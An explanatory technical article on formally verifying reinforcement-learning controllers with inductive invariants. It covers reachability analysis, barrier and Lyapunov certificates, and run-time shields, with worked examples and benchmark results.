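# Training and verifying reinforcement-learning controllers with inductive invariants

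## What does it mean for a learned controller to be correct at every run length?

A controller is a rule that turns the current condition of a machine or process into an action, such as how hard a car should brake. Engineers traditionally derive such rules from equations. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds the rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and stores it as a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers. These networks often perform very well, but nobody can tell from the numbers how the controller will behave in a situation that never came up in training. Formal verification, which proves properties of programs mathematically, can establish some of this behavior. Researchers write a model of the system and a statement of what the controller must achieve and avoid, then look for a proof that covers every run the model allows, however long. The proofs rest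 on an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and the controlled system cannot leave.

### The closed loop

The state *s* of a system is the list of numbers that fixes its condition at one moment. For a cart balancing a pole there are four: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each time step a policy π maps the state to an action, and the next state follows from

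s' = f(s, π(s), w).

Here *f* is the system's dynamics, or physics, and *w* is the disturbance, the part of the change that the policy does not choose, such as a gust of wind or uneven friction. The system and policy form a closed loop because each action affects the next state the policy receives. Some models give *w* a probability distribution. For now, we make the simpler assumption that *w* can take any value in a bounded set W. "Every run" then means every permitted start combined with every possible sequence of disturbances from W. Wang and Zhu use a model of this type in *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*. They assume that *f* is known and consists of polynomial and trigonometric terms, and that *f* and π are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input.

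Correctness at every run length is a property of the policy and its environment interacting in a loop, so checking the network by itself is not enough. A verifier can prove that a policy never outputs "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, which is useful but covers only one decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors compound over a long run.

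Reinforcement learning produces the policy π. A designer writes a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action, for instance one point for every step the pole stays up. The training algorithm runs the current policy for an episode of limited length and adds up the rewards, usually giving later ones less weight. This total is called the return, and the algorithm adjusts the network to increase its expected value. The training objective is therefore an average over starting states and disturbances, and in practice it includes only rewards received before the episode ends. Correctness must hold for every run of every length, so a high expected return does not guarantee it.

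### High averages and bad runs

The mismatch between average return and safety appears even on easy problems. *VESPA* (2026) tested six cart-pole policies, all decision trees or tree ensembles with near-maximal average return, and its verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. A failed proof can be a false alarm, but a search found episodes in which two of the policies broke the safety limit before step 200. Only a few starting states led to these failures, so they barely affected the average return.

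A controller can also reach its goal and still be unsafe. *CORE-RL* (2026) tested a navigation policy trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, in 10,000 noise-free episodes. The policy reached its goal in every episode but exceeded its safety budget in 10.6% of them.

One response is to assign a cost to unsafe behaviour and train the controller under a limit on the expected total cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a limit and notes that it does not guarantee that every trajectory stays below it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, therefore measure the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which exposes policies that meet the limit on average but exceed it in their worst episodes. This test is stricter, but it still uses an average, so a policy could pass it and crash once in a thousand episodes.

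### Three kinds of specification

A specification defines which runs are correct. U is the set of unsafe states, and G is a target set. The horizon H is the number of steps over which the requirement applies, and it can be infinite.

- A safety specification requires that no state up to step H lies in U.
- A reach-avoid specification requires that the run enters G at some step up to H, without touching U on the way.
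- A repeating specification requires that the run completes a sequence of reach-avoid tasks, then completes it again, and so on without end.

*Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) explains that reach-avoid combines two older notions, reachability (getting to desirable states) and invariance (staying out of bad ones). Wang and Zhu define repetition recursively. A run satisfies "repeat ψ" if some finite opening stretch satisfies the task ψ and the rest of the run again satisfies "repeat ψ". In one of their examples, a point moving through a grid of nine rooms must visit one particular room and then circle through four others forever without hitting a wall.

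A finite run is enough to show that a controller has violated a safety specification, because the violation happens at the step where the run enters U. When the horizon is infinite, a finite run can't show that the controller will never reach a target, since a run that has not arrived after a million steps might arrive at the next one. Similarly, a repeating task that seems to have stalled might still resume.

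For a task with a definite end, it helps to state a precondition, the set of states from which the policy may start, and a postcondition, the set of states in which it provably ends. Other parts of a larger design need to rely only on these two sets, U, and the number of steps.

### Inductive invariants

Suppose the horizon is infinite and the aim is safety. Checking steps one after another will never finish. An inductive invariant gets round this with three conditions on a single set I, where S₀ is the set of starting states:

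1. Start: S₀ lies inside I.
2. Safety: I contains no state of U.
3. Step: for every *s* in I and every *w* in W, the next state f(s, π(s), w) is also in I.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, use the same conditions under the names *init*, *safe* and *induction*. Mitra (2026), in *Principles of Safe Autonomy*, a lecture course at the University of Illinois, shows by mathematical induction that these conditions suffice. The state at time 0 is in I by the start condition. If the state at time *t* is in I, then by the step condition so is the state at time *t* + 1, whatever the disturbance. The state is therefore in I at every time, and by the safety condition it is never in U. The step condition does not depend on *t*, so checking it once covers runs of any length.

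The step condition removes the need to check each run length separately, but it must still hold for every state in I and every disturbance in W, and both sets are usually a continuum. Verifying this for a neural network is difficult, and most of the techniques in this field exist to make it feasible.

### A worked example

Take a system with a single number as its state, where x' = x + a + w, and let the policy be π(x) = −0.5x. The closed loop is then

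x' = 0.5x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

The starting states are |x| ≤ 1 and the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 1.5. As a candidate for I, try the starting set itself, |x| ≤ 1. The start condition holds trivially, and so does the safety condition, since no number is both at most 1 and at least 1.5 in size. For the step condition, take any *x* with |x| ≤ 1. Then

|x'| ≤ 0.5|x| + |w| ≤ 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6,

which is less than 1. So I is inductive and the system is safe forever.

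Besides proving safety, the calculation shows how close to zero the state must get. The state starts within 1 of zero and is within 0.6 after one step. Feeding 0.6 back in gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4, and feeding in 0.4 gives 0.3, so after three steps the state is within 0.3 of zero in every run. It stays there, because a state within 0.3 moves to one within 0.25. In general, the bound after *t* steps is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ᵗ, which approaches 0.2 from above. No proof could bring this limit below 0.2 for this policy, because a constant push of *w* = 0.1 holds the state at exactly 0.2.

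This also proves that the system meets a reach-avoid specification with precondition |x| ≤ 1, postcondition |x| ≤ 0.3 and a horizon of three steps. The safety argument alone would not prove this, because a system that never moves satisfies the step condition for any set. Reaching a target requires a separate argument for progress, which the shrinking bound provides here. Since the postcondition lies inside the precondition, the same policy could start again from wherever it finished, which is the starting point for a proof about endless tasks.

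*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to a realistic case, a neural network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys at high concentrations. The network was trained on example doses, without reinforcement learning. The invariant is that the concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit. For each dose, they check that if the current concentration *c* is at or below the limit, then *c* plus the peak contribution of the dose the network proposes is too. Induction over the number of doses extends this to treatment of any length, and a proof assistant checks each logical step. The theorem requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as a dose takes to peak, because otherwise an earlier dose could still be raising the concentration after the measurement.

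### Safe sets that are not inductive

The whole safe region often cannot serve as the invariant, because some safe states lead to unsafe ones. Consider a car whose centre must stay within 1 metre of the middle of its lane. Let *y* be its sideways offset and *v* its sideways movement per time step, so that the next offset is y' = y + v. The state y = 0.9, v = 0.3 is safe, but one step later the offset is 1.2 and the car is out of its lane. The safe region therefore violates the step condition. In this model steering changes *v* only from the next step onward, so no policy could have kept the car in its lane from that state.

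A smaller set that also restricts velocity solves the problem. The set of states with |y| ≤ 1 and |y + v| ≤ 1 is inductive if the policy steers so that v' = −0.5(y + v). The next offset is y + v, which is at most 1 in size, and the offset after that is half of it, so the new state satisfies both conditions. Control theorists call a set *controlled invariant* if from each of its states some admissible action keeps the system inside. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) concerns the largest such set, which contains exactly the states from which the constraints can hold for all future time. For an inverted pendulum, Zhu and colleagues likewise found an invariant much smaller than the region the safety limits permitted. They presume that the excluded states, though they look safe, can lead to a fall.

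Suppose the car always starts in the middle of the lane with no sideways movement. Under the steering rule above, it never leaves the lane, so "in the lane" is true at every step of every run. The set is still not inductive, because it includes the state y = 0.9, v = 0.3, which this car never reaches but from which the next step leaves the lane. A failed step condition therefore shows only that the proposed set is not inductive. The system may still be safe, the set may still contain every state the system reaches, and a stronger set might be inductive.

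The same asymmetry applies to verifiers. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, but it may fail to prove a true one, and practical tools often do. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) tried to prove unlimited-time safety for 22 cruise-control agents, allowing 300 seconds for each. They succeeded for 20 when the sensors were exact and for 5 when the readings carried a small error. The 17 agents left unproved with the small error may include both unsafe agents and safe ones whose proof the tool failed to find. Soundness is also relative to the model, so the proof in the worked example doesn't cover a real system whose disturbance exceeds 0.1.

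### Why test runs cannot settle the question

Testing is appealing because it needs no invariant and often no model. It is also good at finding failures. Zhu and colleagues ran neural controllers on 15 control problems, 1,000 runs each, and saw failures on eight of them, ranging from 8 to 371 failed runs per problem. The controllers for the other seven problems never failed, but 1,000 independent runs without a failure are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

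Lowering that figure takes many more episodes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that it takes at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a policy fails less often than ε. Their simulated humanoid, trained for 300,000 episodes, fell about once in 110,000. Random testing would have needed more episodes than the training had for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. When they compared 50 versions of the agent by random testing, 36 had never failed by the end, so the tests could not rank those 36. Adversarial search, which concentrates on starting states that look dangerous, needed about 3,100 times fewer episodes to find a fall in the median case. It is a much better way to test, but failing to find a fall does not prove that the controller will never fall.

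A small failure rate matters more when a task has no end. A controller with an independent 1-in-110,000 chance of failing on each lap would have only about a 37% chance of completing 110,000 laps, and with no limit on the number of laps, it would certainly fail eventually.

Testing more runs of a fixed length also cannot rule out failures in longer runs. Suppose the policy in the one-number system does nothing, so that x' = x + w. In four steps the disturbance can move the state by at most 0.4, so every run from |x| ≤ 1 stays within 1.4, and even testing every possible start and disturbance would find no failure at that length. But a run that starts at 1 with *w* = 0.1 at every step reaches 1.5 at the fifth step, which is unsafe. The step condition fails after a single step, because |x| ≤ 1 now maps to |x| ≤ 1.1.

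Mitra makes the general point with the Collatz problem, which is whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Computers had found no exception among starting numbers up to 2⁷⁰, but the question was still open when he gave the lecture in January 2026.

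## How does a verifier follow all runs at once?

A simulator takes one state and computes the next. Reachability analysis does this with a whole set of states. It starts with every permitted starting state and computes, for each step, a set that contains every state the closed loop could be in. If none of the sets up to step H overlaps the unsafe set U, all runs of H steps are safe. To prove that the system reaches a target G, it is enough to find a step at which the entire set lies inside G.

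Computing the exact sets is generally intractable once the loop contains a neural network and nonlinear physics, so tools compute over-approximations, which are larger sets that contain the true ones. At each step, the tool first bounds the actions the policy can choose anywhere in the current set. It then bounds where the dynamics can take those states under those actions and any disturbance in W, and the result becomes the current set for the next step.

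*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows by induction that such a procedure is sound. The first set contains all the starting states. If one set contains every state reachable at step *k*, the next set contains everything one step away, and so every state reachable at step *k* + 1. The paper's procedure returns either PROVEN or UNKNOWN, and it returns UNKNOWN for a safe system if the computed sets are too large. Much of the work in this area therefore goes into keeping the sets small.

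### Boxes and straight lines

The simplest set is a box, with one interval per state variable. Boxes take little computation, but they can fail to prove safety even for trivial systems. Take the one-number system from the previous section, x' = x + a + w, with the policy a = −0.5x, disturbances |w| ≤ 0.1 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 1.5. If |x| ≤ 1, the actions lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the intervals gives |x'| ≤ 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6, which overlaps the unsafe states, although the true bound is 0.6. The calculation combines x = 1 with a = 0.5, but at x = 1 this policy always chooses −0.5.

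Bounding the action by functions of the state, instead of by two numbers, solves this problem. Here the function −0.5x is exact, so x + a becomes 0.5x before any interval arithmetic. Neural networks need approximate bounds. A ReLU neuron, for example, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input *z* ranges from −1 to 1, the output lies between 0 and the line (z + 1)/2. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that combines such linear bounds, working from the network's output back to its input. This gives two linear functions of the state with the policy's action always between them, and takes about as much computation as one gradient.

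The sets can also represent relations between variables. A polyhedron, a region with flat faces, can limit the difference between two cars' positions, which a box cannot do directly. Many tools use zonotopes, symmetric polyhedra that take little computation to rotate and stretch.

### Taylor models, Flow* and Verisig

Shapes with flat faces fit curved motion badly. A Taylor model instead encloses a function with a polynomial plus an error interval. Ábrahám's *Hybrid Systems* gives the example of eˣ for *x* between −1 and 1. The polynomial 1 + x stays within 0.8 of eˣ, and 1 + x + x²/2 stays within 0.3.

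Tools add and multiply Taylor models by working on the polynomials and putting the remaining terms into the error. For example, the second model's polynomial can be as large as 2.5, so squaring the model gives a new error of 2 × 2.5 × 0.3 + 0.3² = 1.59. The error becomes more than five times larger, while the function's maximum grows only from 2.7 to 7.4.

Real machines also keep moving between control steps, following differential equations. The tool Flow*, presented in *Flow* (2013), covers all of this motion up to a fixed time horizon with a flowpipe, which is a chain of Taylor models. Each Taylor model consists of a polynomial that approximates the motion over a short stretch of time and an error interval wide enough to guarantee that the two together contain every true trajectory. The set of states at the end of one stretch becomes the starting set for the next. In *Taylor Model Flowpipe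 Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan use polynomials in the initial state and time, which preserves the link between where a run starts and where it ends.

Flow* has no built-in notion of a neural network, so Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, turned the network into differential equations too. Their networks use the sigmoid function σ, whose slope is σ(1 − σ). If *g* starts at 0.5 at time 0 and follows the equation dg/dt = y·g(1 − g), then at time 1 it equals σ(y), the output of a neuron with input y. Each layer becomes one phase of an artificial motion, which they join to the motion of the physical system and pass to Flow*. They used this method to prove that a network trained by reinforcement learning drives an underpowered car up a hill, a standard test problem called Mountain Car.

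*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, instead pushes Taylor models directly through the neurons, processing each layer's neurons in parallel. It was up to 21 times faster than the original Verisig and cut the proof time for a small racing car from over 14 hours to under one. According to *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), however, Taylor models of degree one are often too loose inside a network, and higher degrees take too much computation. That paper therefore uses linear bounds for the network and Taylor models for the rest of the loop.

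### Why the computed sets grow

If a system turns the plane by 45 degrees around the origin at every step and starts from the square |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1, the square stands on a corner after one step. Its corners are √2 from the origin, so the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. A tool that stores only upright boxes must turn this larger box at the next step and enclose it again, which widens it by another factor of √2. After ten steps the box is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as wide as the original square and has 1,024 times its area, but the true set has turned through 450 degrees and coincides with the original square.

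Researchers call this the wrapping effect. A shape that can rotate avoids it in this example, but few shapes fit exactly in a nonlinear system, and later steps can enlarge any excess. Verisig 2.0 counters the effect in two ways. Preconditioning rotates the coordinates to align the set with the axes before the tool draws a box around it. When a Taylor model's error becomes too large, shrink wrapping replaces the model with a slightly bigger set that has no error interval, which the tool can follow more precisely.

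Converting one kind of set to another also loses information. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* explains that when Taylor models follow the physics and zonotopes follow the network, a simple combination of the two loses information about dependencies in every control cycle, and the accumulated error soon makes the result useless.

Taylor polynomials have a further weakness on wide sets, because they match a function best around a single point. For 1/(1 + 25x²), the Taylor series around zero converges only when *x* is within 0.2 of zero. Xie and Alanwar enclosed this function on the interval from −1 to 1 with a degree-10 Taylor polynomial, and the enclosure was 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the function's true range. A degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial, which they fit to the whole interval, gave an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range.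 Sigmoids that switch sharply between two control modes cause the same problem, and replacing Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials turned some UNKNOWN results into PROVEN ones. The replacement makes no difference for purely polynomial dynamics.

### Splitting the starting set

Bounds are tighter on small sets, so verifiers often cut the starting set into pieces and follow each one separately. In the rotation example, cutting each side of the square into 100 parts gives 10,000 small squares. Each still becomes 32 times wider in ten steps, but its half-width grows only from 0.01 to 0.32. After ten steps, all the pieces lie within |x| ≤ 1.31 and |y| ≤ 1.31, whereas the single box had a half-width of 32.

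The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. The same cuts would produce 100 million pieces with four variables and a trillion with six. Marzari and colleagues note that splitting can require exponentially many verification calls in the worst case. Tools reduce the computation by cutting only where the bounds are inconclusive, and along the variable that affects the bounds most. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

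### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, runs the leading tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmark systems with neural controllers, which make 23 problems when variants are counted. Between them, the tools settled 21, proving 14 specifications and finding violations of 7. Eight of the 23 problems are versions of one aircraft collision-avoidance problem, which the tools simplified by fixing in advance how the pilot responds to each advisory.

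Verification results depend heavily on both the method and the policy. In the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables, six of them uncertain at the start, CORA proved the specification in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, and JuliaReach succeeded only from a starting set one hundredth as wide in each uncertain variable. For a robot that must steer around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds with a conventionally trained network and 2.3 seconds with one trained on sets of states.

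Two problems were solved only for smaller sets of starting states. In one, a policy trained by reinforcement learning docks a spacecraft under a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. The policy has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Simulations look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows explosively over the 40-second horizon. JuliaReach proved the property only when the range of starting velocities was halved. The other problem is a cart-pole whose controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run contains 500 control steps at which error can accumulate. Only CORA proved this one, and only when each side of the starting set was shrunk to 40% of its length.

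These controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The tools solved nearly the same problems as in 2025, although some became faster. JuliaReach, for example, cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. The result also depends on how a tool models the control loop. Immrax treats the network as acting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and it found a violation on the single pendulum, while the other three tools proved the specification.

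### From a finite computation to unlimited time

The competition's specifications all have time limits, the longest being 40 seconds, but a step-by-step computation can cover unlimited time if it stops producing new states. Suppose a tool has computed the sets X₀, X₁ and so on up to Xₖ, and Xₖ lies inside the union of the earlier sets. From any state in that union, the next state is also in the union, because states in X₀ move to X₁, states in X₁ move to X₂, and so on until states in Xₖ₋₁ move to Xₖ. The union also contains the starting states, so it is an inductive invariant if it avoids U.

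Less precise bounds sometimes let the verifier finish when exact bounds would not. Take the system x' = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, starting from |x| ≤ 0.1. The exact bounds at the following steps are 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 and so on, approaching 0.2 without reaching it. No set falls inside an earlier one, so the computation never ends. If the tool rounds each bound up to the next multiple of 0.1, the first bound becomes 0.2. The set |x| ≤ 0.2 maps into itself, so the proof is complete after two steps.

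Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker were the first to make this approach work for neural policies, in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*. They used template polyhedra, whose faces point in directions the user picks beforehand. For each direction, an optimiser calculates how far the next set can extend by solving a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. One whole-number variable per neuron represents whether its ReLU is on or off, so the network itself adds no approximation error. For nonlinear physics, they divided the relevant range into small intervals and bounded the result on each.

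In the cruise-control problem, a car follows another that drives at 28 metres per second forever. Boxes lost the relation between the two cars' positions, so the verifier could not rule out a crash. Octagons, which also bound sums and differences of variables, preserved the distance between the cars. But they also bounded the absolute positions, so each new set lay further down the road than the last and the computation never reached an invariant. A custom template solved both problems by bounding the distance and relative speed but not the absolute positions. For the cart-pole, the template bounded only the pole's angle and angular velocity, so the proof does not cover whether the cart stays on its track.

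| System | Shape of sets | Policies proved safe | Average steps until closed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | Custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, small sensor error | Custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | Custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
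| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | Custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. On average, the successful computations closed in fewer steps than a full training episode, which lasted up to 1,000 steps for the ball and the cars and up to 8,000 for the cart-pole. For harder systems, the method needs a person to design a template, and the computation may never close. If a computed set touches U, the result is inconclusive.

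Later work addressed safety over unlimited time for other kinds of network. For example, *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) covers networks with random weights. Other work kept a fixed horizon. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) chose finite-step reachability as the more practical option and achieved safety over whole episodes, but it acknowledges that this guarantee is clearly weaker than one based on an invariant.

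## How can one invariant cover an unlimited number of steps?

Reachability analysis builds an invariant outward from the starting states, and the computation may never finish. Another approach is to propose an invariant and then check it. Sets in many dimensions are hard to describe directly, so researchers usually choose a function that assigns a number to each state and define the proposed invariant as all states where that number is at or below some level. The three conditions on the set then become inequalities on the function, and one check still covers runs of any length. If the inequalities prove a property of the closed loop, the function is called a certificate for that property.

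When the disturbance can take any value in W, the inequalities must hold for every value in W. Other certificates, for disturbances with a known probability distribution, constrain only the expected next value.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety. It is a function E with three properties:

1. E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
2. E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
3. E(s') ≤ E(s) for every state s and every possible next state s'.

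Along any run, E starts at or below zero and never rises, so it is never positive and the run never enters U. The set of states with E(s) ≤ 0 is an inductive invariant.

Zhu and colleagues use this form with a polynomial E. If two functions satisfy the three conditions, so does any weighted average of them, so a convex optimiser can search for a suitable E efficiently. The third condition is stricter than safety requires. In the earlier example, x' = 0.5x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1, starting states |x| ≤ 1 and unsafe states |x| ≥ 1.5, the obvious choice is E(x) = |x| − 1. At x = 0, a disturbance of 0.1 raises E from −1 to −0.9, which violates the condition although the state is still far from the unsafe states. Requiring only that E(s') ≤ 0 whenever E(s) ≤ 0 is enough. This holds here, since |x| ≤ 1 implies |x'| ≤ 0.6. But an average of two functions that satisfy this weaker condition may violate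 it, so the search is no longer convex.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function proves that the state converges to an equilibrium x*, a state that the closed loop stays in once it gets there. The function V must be zero at x*, positive everywhere else, and shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

V(x') ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

After *t* steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so V tends to zero. Since V stays above some positive number outside any small ball around x*, the state must end up inside every such ball. Without a disturbance, the example system is x' = 0.5x, and V = |x| works with κ = 0.5. With the disturbance, no function can prove convergence to zero, because the state can stay at 0.2.

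In a nonlinear system, the inequality usually holds only in some box B around the equilibrium, and a run could leave B while V is still falling. Restricting the proof to the states of B where V is below a level ρ prevents this, provided ρ is chosen so that the next state from any of them is also in B. Since V falls, it stays below ρ, so this smaller set is invariant and every run that starts in it converges. The smaller set is therefore proved to be part of the region of attraction, which is the set of all states from which the system converges.

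In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) turned this into one condition on the box B. At each state in B, either V must be at least ρ, or V must shrink enough and the next state must be in B. Earlier methods required V to shrink everywhere in B, then set ρ to the smallest value of V on the edge of B. Yang and colleagues compare the two approaches on the system x' = 0.9x in the plane, with V the squared distance from the origin and B the square from −1 to 1. The earlier methods certify only the disc that touches the square's sides, 79% of the square. The new condition certifies the whole square, and every run from the square does converge.

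V is almost zero near the equilibrium, so its decrease is also almost zero, and a solver that tolerates small errors can't tell it from no decrease. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, therefore leave a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of the check. Under suitable extra conditions, the proof then shows that the state gets close to the equilibrium, but not that it converges. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proves convergence for a controller that holds an iron ball at a fixed height. Near the equilibrium, the proof uses the system's linear approximation, whose eigenvalues all have real parts of −7.48 or less, so small deviations die out. A solver checks the remaining states. V also decreases on a larger set than the certified one, which suggests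 that the true region of attraction is larger too.

### Reach-avoid certificates

A reach-avoid certificate combines safety with progress. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use a function V with a lower bound, and numbers α > β and ε > 0, such that:

1. V(s) ≤ β for every starting state s.
2. V(s) ≥ α for every unsafe state s.
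3. If s is outside the target G and V(s) ≤ β, then V(s') ≤ V(s) − ε.

V starts at or below β and falls at every step until the run reaches G, so before then V stays below α and the state is never unsafe. V has a lower bound, so it can't keep falling by ε forever. The run must therefore enter G, which contains no unsafe states. The certificate proves nothing about what happens after that, so the policy may drive the state straight out of G again.

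For the example system, let G be the set |x| ≤ 0.3 and try V = |x|, with β = 1 and α = 1.5. Outside G,

|x| − |x'| ≥ |x| − (0.5|x| + 0.1) = 0.5|x| − 0.1 ≥ 0.05.

So V falls by at least 0.05 per step, and falling from 1 to 0.3 takes at most 0.7/0.05 = 14 steps. The earlier calculation showed that three steps are enough. The proof is valid but loose because it uses the small drop near |x| = 0.3 for every step, while the drop at |x| = 1 is at least 0.4.

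A better bound uses the fact that 0.1 is less than |x|/3 outside G. There, |x'| is less than five sixths of |x|, so the state reaches G within seven steps. Subtracting 0.2 from V gives the exact answer, which is three steps. Since |x'| − 0.2 ≤ 0.5(|x| − 0.2), the value of V − 0.2 at least halves at every step. It starts at 0.8 or less, so after three steps it is at most 0.1, and then |x| ≤ 0.3.

In practice, the bound on arrival time can be far looser than this. Mandal and colleagues used ε = 10⁻⁷ for a spacecraft docking task, so the certificate alone allows up to ten million steps for each unit that V falls. In simulation, policies with networks of similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

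### Searching with counterexamples

The proofs are short once someone has found the function. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that algebraic equations yield Lyapunov functions for linear systems, and that for polynomial systems there is sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For other systems, researchers increasingly train a neural network to be the certificate. The usual procedure is counterexample-guided synthesis:

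1. **Sample** states from the region of interest.
2. **Fit** the certificate, and often the policy too, until the inequalities hold at every sampled state. The training loss contains terms such as max(0, V(s') − V(s) + ε), which is zero when V falls by at least ε.
3. **Verify** the inequalities over the whole region, including all the states between the samples.
4. **Return** any state where an inequality fails to the set of samples, and go back to step 2. If the verifier proves that there is no such state, the certificate is valid.

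Only the verification step has to be sound. Sampling and fitting can use any heuristic, because a bad candidate will fail the check. Mandal and colleagues, for example, also add points close to each counterexample, so that the network changes its behavior around that state instead of memorizing the state alone. The loop is not guaranteed to end.

Several kinds of verifier can carry out the third step. An SMT solver, such as dReal, decides whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. Given the negation of the inequality, it either finds a violation or proves that none exists. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that SMT solvers scale poorly, while interval methods need much less computation but often give bounds too wide to be useful on large regions. Ledesma Martin and Pauli instead divide the region into boxes and enclose the nonlinear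 dynamics between linear bounds. They then use mixed-integer programming to find an upper bound on V(x') − V(x) in each box. If every upper bound is negative, V decreases throughout the region.

Verification is easier if the form of the function guarantees some of the inequalities. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do this with V(x) = ½‖g(x) − g(0)‖², where *g* is a type of network that can stretch or shrink distances only by factors within a chosen range. V is zero at the origin, and it is positive elsewhere because two different states can't have the same output, so only the decrease remains to check. However, V is quadratic in the network's output, which generally makes the optimisation slower.

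### What a failed search means

Every safe system has a barrier certificate. One such certificate is the function that equals −1 on every state the system can reach and +1 on every other state. It never rises along a run because reachable states lead only to reachable states. But this function may be too complicated to write as a low-degree polynomial or a small network, so failing to find a certificate of a particular form does not show that the system is unsafe.

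Zhu and colleagues saw this when they varied the degree of their polynomials. For an inverted pendulum, they found no adequate invariant of degree 2 within two hours but found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. A higher degree can also slow the search, because the solver has more coefficients to find. For a platoon of eight cars, the search took 173 seconds at degree 2 and 540 seconds at degree 4, and it timed out at degree 8.

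A counterexample from the verifier gives more information than a timeout. Like any failed step condition, though, it rules out only the candidate invariant being checked, because the system may never reach the state in the counterexample.

### Correcting a neural policy at run time

Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, then searched for a much simpler program that imitates it. They verified the program instead of the network because that is easier. For the pendulum, with angle η and angular velocity ω, one such program is the formula −12.05η − 5.87ω. The search makes small random changes to the coefficients and moves them in the direction that brings the program's actions closer to the network's, with a large penalty for runs that become unsafe. A solver then looks for a polynomial barrier certificate.

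One program often can't be proved safe from every starting state. In this version of the counterexample loop, a counterexample is a starting state that no proof covers yet. The algorithm tries to find a program and invariant for all the starting states. If that fails, it halves the size of the region around the counterexample until a proof succeeds, then moves on to another uncovered state. For the Duffing oscillator, the first program's invariant did not include the starting state (2.249, 2), and a second program covered the rest. The final controller uses the first program inside that program's invariant and the second program elsewhere. The union of the two invariants is inductive because each program keeps the state inside its own invariant.

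This proof applies to the program, but the network usually performs better. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran both together, with the program as a shield. At each step, the shield uses the model to predict where the network's action would lead. If the predicted state is inside the invariant, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the program acts, which keeps the state in the invariant. The table gives results from 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each.

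| System | Unsafe runs, network alone | Shield interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle, network with shield | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 10% | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 5% | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21% | 694 | 1,135 |

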